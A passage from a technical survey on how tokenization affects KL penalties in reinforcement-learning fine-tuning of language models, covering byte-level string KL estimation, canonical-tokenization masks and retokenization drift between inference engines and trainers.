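The probability of the next character is the ratio of the probabilities in two rows. After "ca", the reference model assigns "b" a probability of 0.57/0.68 = 0.838. Multiplying these ratios gives the string probability, 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.838 = 0.57.

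Full coverings grow exponentially with the length of the text. For GPT-2, the covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 sequences, but one of them, which ends with the token for " world", holds 98% of the probability. Vieira and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps only the K most probable groups of sequences at each step and makes the running time proportional to the length of the text. They compared the next-byte distributions at smaller values of K with those at K = 128. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.00025 at K = 2 and 0.00004 at K = 8, with little improvement beyond that. Speed fell from 115 bytes per second at K = 2 to 65 at K = 8 and 5 at K = 128. The comparison can't detect probability that was also missed at K = 128. The method also depends on a few tokenizations having most of the probability, which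 Vieira and colleagues don't expect of models trained on randomly varied tokenizations.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan et al., 2024) and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu et al., 2025) reduce computation by dropping non-canonical sequences. Hayase and colleagues use the fact that, setting aside the rules that split text into chunks before merging, a BPE sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighboring tokens is. Most of the text then has only one possible tokenization, and the alternatives form a few short branches near its end. Their method, ByteSampler, tracks those branches as each byte arrives.

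To compare costs, Hayase and colleagues took random 100-character excerpts and counted the tokens that a model must process to condition on each one correctly. Ordinary tokenization needs 23.5 on average, ByteSampler 24.2, and Phan and colleagues' method 25.6 with caching or 73.0 without. The full covering would need about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Hayase and colleagues also measured speed and prediction error on 100-byte excerpts with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

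| Method | Loss (nats per byte) | Bytes per second | Failed excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteSampler | 0.986 | 620 | 0% |
| Beam, K = 1 | 1.022 | 153 | 25.6% |
| Beam, K = 3 | 0.986 | 118 | 1.5% |
| Beam, K = 10 | 0.986 | 48 | 1.4% |
| Beam, K = 128 | 0.986 | 4.7 | 1.4% |

A beam fails when none of the sequences it kept can continue the text. The losses cover only the excerpts where every method succeeded.

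### What "exact" leaves out

Hayase and colleagues count a method as exact if it is correct apart from the probability of non-canonical sequences. This standard is sensible for generating text but risky for estimating the string KL, which differs from simpler scores because of those sequences.

Only one canonical sequence spells out a complete response x and then ends, so the sum over canonical sequences has a single term, π(enc(x)). The log-ratio from this sum is therefore the canonical log-ratio, which can average below zero. Normalising the next-byte probabilities at every step produces proper distributions, so the KL between them can't be negative. But these distributions belong to altered models that never generate a non-canonical sequence.

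Hayase and colleagues estimated how much probability models give to non-canonical tokenizations by blocking every next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. On English text, this lowered the loss by 0.00029 nats per byte for OLMo 2 1B and by 0.00021 for the 7B version, or about 1.2 and 0.8 nats over a 4,000-byte response. A KL estimate that uses only canonical tokenizations omits this probability for both the policy and the reference model. Before fine-tuning, the two omissions cancel. The error grows if fine-tuning changes how often the policy produces non-canonical tokens, which is also when a developer would want the string KL.

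Beam search is the safer choice for measuring such a change because it keeps non-canonical sequences that are probable enough. On the opening of the WikiText test set, which has odd spacing, Llama 3.2 1B's loss was 0.76 bits per byte with canonical scoring and 0.64 with beam search. A method restricted to canonical sequences would probably miss much of that difference.

### Adding up the KL over bytes

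With next-byte probabilities for both models, the chain rule gives the string KL directly:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{str}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the i-th byte, and both models condition on the preceding text, regardless of which tokens produced it. Amini and colleagues state this rule for strings over any alphabet, so it holds for bytes as well as tokens.

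In the "ab"/"c" example, the first byte is "a" with probability 0.70 under the policy and 0.50 under the reference model, so the KL at that position is 0.082. After "a", both models write "b" with probability 1, so the second byte adds nothing and the total, 0.082, is the string KL.

The prefixes must come from the policy, and can be obtained by decoding its sampled responses. The estimate is unbiased if the next-byte probabilities are exact, and taking their logarithm then adds no error. Approximating these probabilities with a beam introduces a systematic error, which a wider beam reduces.

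Amini and colleagues' lower-noise estimator adds up exact next-symbol divergences in the same way, but over tokens. It uses Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the sample. This keeps the mean the same and can't increase the variance, because it removes the randomness in the choice of the next symbol. Both models already compute their full next-token distributions, so the averaging adds little computation.

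Amini and colleagues tested the estimator on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The plain log-ratio and the new estimator both gave a KL of 6.76 nats, but the new estimator reduced the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. The k3 estimator did much worse, giving 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, because its inverse ratio ρ/π becomes very large in the rare cases when the policy generates a negative review that is likely under the reference model.

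The lower variance also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each gradient estimator, using different penalty strengths. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. All these runs used GPT-2's tokens, so they measured and penalized the token-sequence KL. The same technique estimates the string KL when applied to bytes, where each position has only 257 possible outcomes (256 bytes and the end of the text).

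### Is the correction worth its cost?

To penalize the string KL, training can keep the policy gradient over the sampled tokens and replace the token log-ratio in the reward with the string log-ratio. The average gradient is then correct because the sampled tokens are a fair draw from the policy's tokenizations of the text they form. This avoids differentiating through the sum over tokenizations, but scoring takes more computation.

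This still takes considerable computation. At the speeds measured for the 1-billion-parameter model, a 4,000-byte response takes about 6 seconds with ByteSampler, 34 seconds with a beam of 3 and 14 minutes with a beam of 128, and the developer has to score it under both models. Ordinary scoring needs one parallel pass per model. Chirkova and colleagues' sampler, at their setting of 30 samples per text, could need nearly 4 million evaluations of short token sequences for 1,000 words. Batching would shorten these times, but they would still add noticeably to a run that scores hundreds of thousands of long responses.

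Penalizing the string KL removes the segmentation term, which is close to zero for short English answers and was 1.4 nats in the earlier 1,000-word example. At β = 0.005, even 1.4 nats changes the reward by only 0.007. For most runs, it is better to use these methods to measure the string KL on a few hundred saved responses and check whether its gap from the token-sequence KL is large or growing. A gap of several nats in a multilingual run with a strong penalty might justify the extra computation needed to correct every update.

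None of these papers fine-tunes a model with a penalty on the string KL, so there is no direct evidence on whether it would improve the result. The most similar method trains models from scratch. In *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026) trained models of about 100 million parameters that take in bytes and learn where to place their own token boundaries. The ideal objective would sum the probability of the text over all possible boundaries. They instead maximise the average log-probability given sampled boundaries, drawing only one set per text. By Jensen's inequality, this average is a lower bound on the ideal objective. Raising a lower bound is a safe way to raise a likelihood, but the same approach doesn't work for a KL penalty, because the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true difference.

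## Restricting models to canonical tokenizations

Instead of estimating the string KL, a developer can change both models so that they produce only canonical token sequences. Each string then has a single token sequence, so the segmentation term is zero and the token-sequence KL equals the string KL.

### Conditioning and masking

Vieira and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Global canonicalisation conditions the model on the whole sequence being canonical:

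$$\rho_{\mathrm{glob}}(t)=\begin{cases}\rho(t)/Z & \text{if } t \text{ is canonical}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here Z is the model's canonicality rate. This is the only distribution over canonical sequences that keeps their relative probabilities. Generating complete responses and discarding the non-canonical ones samples from it, and takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about three when Z is 0.35. Sampling from it token by token is intractable, because each next token's probability depends on the chance that the rest of the response stays canonical, and computing that chance means summing over every possible continuation.

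Local canonicalisation is a cheap approximation. At each position it masks every token that would make the sequence non-canonical, setting its probability to zero, and then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The result can differ from the global version, as in the earlier example where [a] can be followed by b or c:

| Token sequence | Original ρ | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
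| [ab] | 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.49 |
| [a, b] | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| [a, c] | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.02 |
| [c] | 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.49 |

The mask allows [a] as a first token because [a] alone is canonical. It then blocks [b], so all the probability after [a] goes to [c], and the string "ac" becomes twice as likely as before. In general,

$$\rho_{\mathrm{loc}}(t)=\frac{\rho(t)}{w(t)}$$

for canonical t, where w(t) is the product, over all positions, of the probability that the mask left in place. For [a, c] this is 1 × 0.5. Vieira and colleagues call the change in relative probabilities warping.

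Other token-by-token constraints have the same problem. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three random bits, constrained so that exactly one is 1. The three valid strings should each have probability 1/3, but masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. According to *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), exact conditioning would weight each next token by the model's chance of completing a valid sequence after it.

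The canonicality mask usually causes little warping, since the blocked tokens have little probability at most positions. The warping can still be large for particular words. For example, Gemma splits "tongueless" into the non-canonical [tongue, less] about half the time. After [tongue], the mask would block [less], and the model would have to continue with some other text.

### Checking each token

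The simplest check decodes the sequence, encodes the text again and compares the result with the original sequence. Under BPE, the check needs only the last token and the candidate next token, since canonicality depends only on neighboring pairs. Vieira and colleagues make it faster by looking for a merge that joins the end of one token to the start of the next and comes early enough in the merge list to prevent the pair from forming. For example, the encoder never produces [Th, ing] because the h joins the letters after it before the merge T + h can be applied, so the result is [T, hing].

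Chatzi and colleagues avoid checking the whole vocabulary at every position by using the Gumbel-Max trick, which samples a token by adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and picking the token with the highest total. Their method ranks tokens by these totals and takes the first one that keeps the sequence canonical. This gives an exact sample from the masked distribution. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.98, the method checks fewer than 1.03 tokens on average. In their German experiments, generation took 0.018–0.020 seconds per token without the restriction and 0.018–0.023 with it.

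Pre-tokenization rules, which split text into chunks before any merging, make the check less reliable. In GPT-2, for example, when a letter follows two newlines, a check based only on the merge list would block the canonical pair of newline tokens and allow the double-newline token instead. Vieira and colleagues collected the pairs that their check wrongly rejected in a corpus of canonical text and added them as exceptions, but these sometimes let non-canonical sequences through. Chatzi and colleagues' theorem on non-canonical prefixes holds only if the rules never split the beginning of a chunk they would otherwise keep whole. Real rules sometimes do this with whitespace and English contractions.

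The two divergences are equal whenever each string has exactly one permitted token sequence, even if that sequence isn't the canonical one. The check based only on merges meets this requirement, although it forces the model to use some sequences that didn't appear in its training data. Adding the exceptions can give a string two permitted tokenizations, which brings back a small segmentation term.

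Constraining output to a format such as JSON doesn't automatically make its tokenization canonical. According to *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), the common libraries Outlines, XGrammar and LLGuidance accept any tokenization of a valid string. In the paper's tests, Qwen3-8B chose from lists of 500 to 5,000 permitted strings, and a constraint that allowed only canonical tokenizations produced the same tokens in every sample as one that allowed any tokenization. But these runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so they provide little evidence about sampling at temperature 1.

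### Conditioning lowers the divergence by −log Z

Let p be the true distribution over token sequences in the training data. It contains only canonical sequences, because the encoder produced all of them. For each of these, ρ<sub>glob</sub>(t) = ρ(t)/Z, and therefore

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{\rho_{\mathrm{glob}}(t)}=\log\frac{p(t)}{\rho(t)}+\log Z$$

Averaging over p gives the result of Vieira and colleagues:

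$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\rho)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\rho_{\mathrm{glob}})=-\log Z$$

Since Z is at most 1, the reduction is never negative. It doesn't depend on p, so a good model and a bad one gain equally if they have the same canonicality rate. For the local version, the same steps give a reduction equal to the average of −log w(t) over p, which is also never negative but does depend on the text.

Vieira and colleagues measured both reductions on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and on WikiText. The table sets the local reductions beside the global ones that gave the canonicality rates earlier, in bits per string:

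| Model | Local, Penn Treebank | Local, WikiText | Global, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.9–2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.8–0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

These are small gains on losses of 160 to 370 bits. The mask barely helps Llama on the Penn Treebank but beats exact conditioning on WikiText, probably because WikiText's odd spacing leads the models to put more probability on non-canonical tokens at positions along the text.

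### Closer in tokens, not necessarily in text

Chatzi and colleagues independently proved that the mask brings a model closer to p. Their theorem assumes that the model gives positive probability to everything that has positive probability under p. Under this assumption, the masked model is strictly closer if, after some prefix, the original model could produce both a token that breaks canonicality and a canonical alternative that the training distribution contains.

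They caution that masking need not bring the model's distribution over strings closer to the truth. For a masked model, the KL from p is the same over token sequences and over strings. For the original model, the string KL may already be much lower than the token-sequence KL, so a reduction in the token-sequence KL does not show that the string KL has also fallen.

Suppose people write "ab" 70% of the time and "c" 30% of the time, and a model gives [ab] 0.40, [a, b] 0.30 and [c] 0.30. The model gives both strings the correct probability, so its string KL from the truth is zero, but its token-sequence KL is 0.392. Conditioning on canonical output removes [a, b] and changes the probabilities to 0.571 for "ab" and 0.429 for "c". The token-sequence KL falls by −ln 0.70 = 0.357, in line with the theorem, to 0.035. The string KL rises to 0.035 as well.

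The reason is that conditioning doesn't return the probability of [a, b] to the string "ab". It spreads that probability over all canonical sequences in proportion. Write s(x) = ρ(enc(x) | x) for the canonical share, the part of a string's probability that its canonical tokenization holds. The conditioned model then has

$$\rho_{\mathrm{glob}}(x)=\rho(x)\,\frac{s(x)}{Z}$$

so it fits real text better only if −log s(x), averaged over that text, is less than −log Z. This can fail for a real model. On the opening of the WikiText test set, counting non-canonical tokenizations improved the loss of Llama 3.2 1B by 0.12 bits per byte. Conditioning gives back 1.5 bits per string, so at that rate any passage longer than about 13 bytes would become less likely.

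Because of this gap in the theory, Chatzi and colleagues also compared output quality. They took responses that had become non-canonical and resampled the rest from that point, with and without the restriction. In German, across four tasks and two models, canonical generation scored the same in two comparisons and 0.01 or 0.02 lower in the other six. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems, for example, fell from 0.63 to 0.62 for Qwen and stayed at 0.37 for Llama. The differences are within or close to the margins of error, and they concern only the responses that the restriction affects.

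### What the KL penalty becomes

In fine-tuning, a developer can restrict the policy, the reference model or both. With global canonicalisation, the "ab"/"c" example from the start gives these values:

| Restricted model | Token-sequence KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.786 |
| Policy only | 0.022 |
| Reference only | infinite |
| Both | 0.012 |

**Policy only.** Let π be any policy that produces only canonical sequences. On those sequences ρ(t) = Z ρ<sub>glob</sub>(t), where Z now belongs to the reference model. The algebra of the previous theorem then gives

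$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\mathrm{glob}})-\log Z$$

In the example, 0.022 = 0.012 + 0.010. The offset −log Z depends on the prompt and the reference model but not on the policy, so it doesn't affect the policy's gradient, but it keeps the logged KL from ever reaching zero. The offset also varies between prompts, which adds noise if training compares rewards across prompts. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the offset cancels.

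Computing ρ<sub>glob</sub> token by token is intractable, but if a developer masks the policy and leaves the reference model unmasked, the KL penalty pulls the policy toward ρ<sub>glob</sub> without computing it. Vieira and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned GPT-2 small and medium with a canonical output layer and a KL term to the original, unrestricted model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the restriction improved the loss by at most 0.3 bits per string.

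The penalty has to use the policy's masked probabilities. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) train models to write in a fixed format. They sample under a grammar mask but compute the KL term from both models' unmasked probabilities, because rescaling the probabilities after masking can make a valid but unlikely sequence look likely. If a developer did the same with a canonicality mask, the average log-ratio in the example would be −0.335, so it would no longer be a KL divergence, which is never negative. The policy could lower this average further by moving probability onto blocked sequences, which it never samples.

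Experience with other masks also favors using the same mask for sampling and training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model, describes cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling, then applying the saved masks to the policy during training, because a mismatch destabilises the updates. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that differentiating through the masked probabilities gives a correct policy gradient. On the largest map of the strategy game it studies, agents trained this way solved the task after 18% of the training steps, compared with 49% for agents that used the mask only for sampling. Removing the mask after training lowered the average score from 40 to 17. Masked actions receive no direct gradient, so training doesn't teach the agent to avoid them. Non-canonical tokens are much rarer than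 invalid moves in a game, but a developer who trains with a canonicality mask should probably keep it in deployment.

If only the reference model is restricted, the KL is infinite from the first step, because the unrestricted policy can always produce sequences to which the reference assigns zero probability. The computed value may still be finite, because implementations often mask a token by replacing its score with a large negative number. With Huang and Ontañón's example of −10<sup>8</sup>, one non-canonical token adds about 100 million nats to the log-ratio, which takes 10 million off the reward at β = 0.1. About 4% of Llama 3.1 8B's English mathematics responses would incur this penalty.

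If both models are masked to permit the same sequences, one per string, the token-sequence KL equals the string KL exactly. With local masks, it is easy to compute from the masked next-token probabilities. But this penalty keeps the policy close to the locally masked reference model ρ<sub>loc</sub>, whose probabilities are distorted. It differs from the policy-only penalty by the average of −log w(t) over the policy's samples. That average changes as the policy changes, so the two penalties have different gradients. Masking only the policy is simpler and more faithful to the reference model's relative probabilities.

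### The price in text

Restricting the models makes the two divergences agree partly by changing the models' distributions over text. This is why the table's value of 0.012 differs from the original models' string KL of 0.082.

Using ρ<sub>glob</sub> as the reference for the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each string x by s(x)/Z, where s(x) is the string's canonical share. Compared with the string KL, this adds −ln s(x) nats to the penalty for writing x, less an offset of −ln Z that is the same for every string. Gemma's canonical share for "tongueless" is 0.474, which adds 0.75 nats. Its share for the invented word "Hypnopaturist" is only 0.0004, which adds 7.8 nats. At β = 0.1, a response containing that word needs 0.78 more reward to make up for the added penalty, which is most of the value of a correct answer when rewards are 0 or 1. Later uses of the word probably add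 less, because models tend to repeat their earlier split.

Under the ordinary token-sequence penalty, with a reward that depends only on the text, the best policy keeps the reference model's preferred split of "Hypnopaturist" and incurs no extra penalty for it. Restricting the policy to canonical tokenizations removes this option, and the best policy becomes proportional to ρ(x) s(x) e<sup>r(x)/β</sup>. Vieira and colleagues warn that requiring canonical tokenizations may disproportionately affect rare and unconventional spellings.

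The token-sequence KL from ρ<sub>glob</sub> to ρ is exactly −ln Z, so by the data processing inequality, the restriction changes the distribution over strings by a KL of at most −ln Z. It is therefore safest on short English answers, where Z is close to 1 and the segmentation term is usually negligible. It can distort the text most in the languages where developers have the most reason to use it.

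## When sampled text is tokenized again before training

A pipeline can also end up with only canonical sequences by accident if it stores the policy's output as text and tokenizes that text again for training. The policy may still sample [a, b], but the pipeline computes the loss and the KL penalty on [ab].

### How the sampled tokens get lost

Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses an inference engine, which runs the policy to generate responses, and a separate trainer program, which scores them and updates the weights. For a single question and answer, the engine can pass its tokens straight to the trainer. This is harder with agents, which call tools and read the results over many turns. Another program, the harness, builds each prompt and runs the tools. Most harnesses call the engine through a chat interface modelled on OpenAI's, which traditionally returned only text,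 so the trainer had to rebuild the tokens from it.

*No More Retokenization Drift* is an October 2025 post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, by the team behind Agent Lightning, Microsoft's software for training agents. It describes three causes of mismatch between the tokens a policy samples and the tokens it is trained on. Only one of them, non-unique tokenization, leaves the text unchanged. For example, the policy writes "HAVING" as [H, AVING] and the trainer's encoder returns [HAV, ING].

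Tool calls and chat templates can change the text itself. The inference engine parses a tool call into a structured object, and other software later turns the object back into text, often with different spacing. Some parsers repair invalid JSON, so the trainer receives a valid call that the policy never wrote. A chat template turns a list of messages into one string with markers for each speaker, and the inference and training software may use different templates. According to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's reasoning from before the latest user message, and some harnesses send terminal output as user messages, so reasoning disappears in the middle of a task.

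Dong and Qin constructed cases to check how often these two causes preserve the text. Re-applying a chat template left the text unchanged in two of six cases, and rewriting a tool call changed it in all nine. No case changed the tokens while keeping the text the same.

### Effects on the KL and the gradient

When re-encoding preserves the text, the trainer computes the canonical log-ratio, which can average below zero. The training log then omits the segmentation term, even if the policy's tokenization is drifting.

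The gradient changes too. The table below shows how strongly one training step pushes each sequence's score in the "ab"/"c" example, with a reward of 1 for "ab" and 0 for "c". The trainer subtracts the k1 penalty from the reward with β = 1, then subtracts the average from each resulting signal, much as GRPO does within a group.

| Sequence | Reward, sampled tokens | Reward, re-encoded | Penalty, sampled tokens | Penalty, re-encoded |
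|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ab] | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.396 | −0.065 |
| [a, b] | +0.09 | 0 | −0.785 | 0 |
| [c] | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.389 | +0.065 |

Re-encoding gives [ab] the credit for samples of [a, b]. This is fairly harmless for the reward, since the total push toward the text "ab" is still 0.21. The effect on the penalty is worse. When computed on the sampled tokens, the penalty strongly discourages [a, b], which the reference model rarely uses. After re-encoding, it has no effect on [a, b] and slightly discourages [ab]. The proof that both divergences have the same best policy assumes a penalty on the sampled tokens, so it doesn't cover this case.

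If re-encoding changes the text, the log-ratio is no longer computed on what the policy wrote. If reasoning is deleted, both models also score the tokens after it in a different context. The resulting error can make the KL estimate too high or too low.

### Importance ratios

Many training algorithms take several steps on one batch, so the samples come from a slightly older policy. To correct for this, they weight each token by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy. A trainer can recompute the older policy's probability or copy it from the inference engine.

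Recomputing the probabilities hides the problem. If the trainer evaluates both policies on [HAV, ING], every ratio starts at 1, as it would in a correct pipeline. Copying the engine's probabilities can reveal the problem, but the ratios are then meaningless because the engine's probability for H is paired with the trainer's probability for HAV. If the two token sequences have different lengths, the probabilities can't be paired one to one, and the program may crash.

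The same contrast appears when a template deletes reasoning. Suppose the policy gives a command a probability of 0.9 after its reasoning and 0.2 without it. Before any update, the ratio is 0.2/0.2 = 1 if the trainer recomputes the old probability without the reasoning, but 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 if it copies the probability from sampling.

vLLM argues that token-level importance sampling can't repair the mismatch, because the discrepancy is not at the level of individual tokens. In the small example, the trainer receives [ab] 70% of the time after re-encoding, although the policy samples it only 40% of the time. The correct importance weight for [ab] is therefore 0.40/0.70 = 0.571, which is the canonical tokenization's share of the string probability. Computing it requires a sum over tokenizations. There is no correct weight for [a, b], because the trainer never receives it.

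### Different probabilities for the same tokens

Importance weights can help with a different problem, where the engine and the trainer assign different probabilities to the same tokens. This happens because the two programs use different numerical routines, and rounding depends on the order of operations. Since both score the same sequence, the trainer can weight each token by the ratio of the two probabilities.

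These rounding differences can ruin a run even without re-encoding. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared vLLM with an engine whose log-probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while the run with the matching engine reached 0.753. In a smaller model trained with GRPO and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps. The estimated KL between the current and older policies meanwhile stayed nearly flat, so a normal-looking KL log doesn't rule out this problem either.

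vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) addresses the cause by making both programs round in the same way, with an overhead of 25% in its test. This does nothing about re-encoding, since two programs that agree perfectly on [HAV, ING] are still scoring tokens the policy didn't sample.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) faced both problems when they trained a 122-billion-parameter agent. Each layer of their model sends every token to 8 of 256 subnetworks, called experts, and a rounding difference can change which ones it picks. They kept the sampled tokens, and they recorded the engine's choice of experts and reused it in training. Together, the two measures reduced the average gap between the trainer's and the engine's log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013 per token, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

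Their reference model still selected its own experts, so the KL was positive before training had changed anything. They therefore turned off the KL terms.

### Carrying token IDs through the pipeline

The direct remedy is to store the IDs of the sampled tokens and train on those, an approach called token-in, token-out. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM's chat interface can return these IDs alongside the text. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that uses token IDs at every stage. *Polar* (2026) copies the sampled tokens from the inference engine's responses and excludes all other tokens from the loss.

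Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces the method to never re-encoding decoded tokens. The pipeline keeps one growing list of tokens for each task. It decodes the policy's output to find tool calls but never puts the decoded text back into the list. When a tool returns a result, the pipeline tokenizes only that message and appends the resulting tokens.

To find the right markers to put around the new message, the pipeline renders a dummy conversation with and without a tool result and keeps the extra tokens. This works only if adding a tool result leaves everything before it unchanged. Of the 19 model families that Hugging Face checked, 18 met this condition. Qwen3's template failed because it adds an empty reasoning block to the last assistant message and removes the block once another message follows. Changing one line of the template fixed it.

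The training framework Miles, which LMSYS describes, has the stricter requirement that all the tokens of one turn, prompt and response, form an exact prefix of the next turn's prompt. Miles therefore uses modified templates that keep old reasoning, with small corrections for particular models. For example, Qwen3 stops generating at its end-of-message marker, but its template puts a newline after that marker, so Miles adds the newline. An automatic check then compares the stored tokens with a fresh rendering of the conversation. Because it compares the decoded text between markers and ignores differences in tokenization, it wouldn't detect stored tokens that had been re-encoded by mistake.

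Preserving the sampled tokens is not enough if the engine received re-encoded ones. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the policy samples [h, aving], the harness sends the text back, and the engine's next prompt contains [hav, ing]. The policy's next response depends on [hav, ing], so a trainer that puts [h, aving] back into that prompt scores the response in a different context from the one it was sampled in. Yang and colleagues' pipeline makes this substitution when the texts match. Their check of 1,402 samples found no re-encoded tokens among those that carry gradient, but it doesn't count differences in the context.

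He et al. instead join two calls into one training sample only when the tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new sample. In their coding runs, only 36% of task attempts remained a single sample, and the average attempt produced 2.4 samples. This takes more computation because the trainer processes shared text repeatedly.

Some agents also summarize their own history when it gets too long, which removes the earlier tokens from the prompt. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last summary as a prompt and training only on what follows, which may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

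### How far re-encoding moves an update

Dong and Qin measured the effect on a single update. From one checkpoint, they trained on a batch of eight responses with the tokens as sampled. They then went back to the checkpoint and trained on the same responses with some tokens split in two. The text, rewards and advantages (each response's reward relative to others for the same prompt) were identical. Each update took four optimisation steps.

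They measured the distance between two updates ΔW and ΔW′, the resulting changes in the trainable weights, relative to the updates' average length:

$$c=\frac{\|\Delta W-\Delta W'\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\Delta W\|+\|\Delta W'\|\right)}$$

For comparison, they also trained from the same checkpoint on a different batch. The ratio R is the average c caused by splitting tokens divided by the average c caused by changing the batch. At R = 1, splitting tokens moves the update as far as changing the batch does.

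The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to add three-digit numbers using a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Splitting one random token per response, about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556. The experiments also measured whether the changes pointed in the same direction from batch to batch, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical changes.

| Tokens split | R | Alignment across batches |
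|---|---|---|
| One per response, latest possible | 0.433 | 0.026 |
| One per response, random | 0.556 | 0.037 |
| One per response, earliest possible | 0.715 | 0.160 |
| 3%, random | 0.475 | 0.026 |
| 10%, random | 0.730 | 0.067 |
| 33%, random | 0.945 | 0.145 |

R rose with the share of split tokens in all four models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. Training all the weights instead of an adapter lowered the average R from 0.764 to 0.511. These are large effects, because updates on two different batches already differed greatly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.308.

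Splitting the earliest possible token moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. An early split changes the context for more of the response, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the results still differed when Dong and Qin compared responses with the same share of tokens after the first split. The earliest and latest splittable tokens also differ in identity and probability, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position.

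Alignment matters because random changes tend to cancel over many batches, while changes in a shared direction add up. Changing the batch gave an alignment of about 0.01. The shared part would outweigh the random part after about eight batches with a third of the tokens split, and after about 40 with 3% split. This calculation assumes all the batches start from the same checkpoint. Alignment was still 0.092 at a later checkpoint, but the researchers didn't test whether the direction had stayed the same.

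They also predict, but did not test, that R grows with batch size, because larger batches average out the differences between batches but not the shared effect of re-encoding.

### How often it happens, and whether it hurts

All these experiments changed far more tokens than ordinary re-encoding does. In a separate audit, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses from each of the four models in three settings, decoded them and encoded them again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, re-encoding changed 5.2% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses when the prompts used a chat template and 4.1% when they didn't. It changed at most 0.39% of responses for the other models, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B on addition. In every setting, it changed at most 0.08% of tokens.

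Real re-encoding also mostly merges tokens, whereas the experiments split them. Of 274 altered stretches, re-encoding merged tokens that the policy had sampled separately in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split a token in only 8. The responses offered too few opportunities to test merging at comparable rates.

To test whether the effect on updates also affects accuracy, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K in 18 preregistered pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same fixed pool of responses, but one kept the sampled tokens and the other had 10% of them split. The run with the sampled tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 of the 18 pairs. If neither version had an advantage, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

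The size of the advantage is much less certain. Across all 18 pairs, it averaged 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). The registered analysis dropped two pairs in which the sampled-token run ended below 10% accuracy, which raised the average to 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6). Dong and Qin give more weight to the result for all 18 pairs, because dropping only pairs where the sampled-token run did badly favors the sampled-token version. Accuracy was noisy even between runs that differed only in the order of their batches, where the difference had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

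If there is any harm, it comes from splitting more than 100 times as many tokens as the audit found changed. The runs also did not sample new responses from the updated policy, so they can't show whether small changes would build up in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Why no weighting makes the updates agree

Dong and Qin also prove a limit on what reweighting can do. The setup has two models that generate the four strings aa, ab, ba and bb with the same probabilities. The coarse model has one token per string, and the fine model has one token per character. Each model is a table of scores with one row for every possible prefix, and a softmax turns each row into probabilities.

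Now train both on a sampled ab. For each sampled token, the gradient step adds

$$\lambda\,(e-\pi)$$

to the row it came from. Here e is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, π is the row's current probabilities, and λ is any weight, however the algorithm computes it.

The coarse model has a single row, so the step lowers the scores of ba and bb in proportion to their probabilities. This changes the ratio between them:

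$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)}=\lambda\,\big(\pi(bb)-\pi(ba)\big)$$

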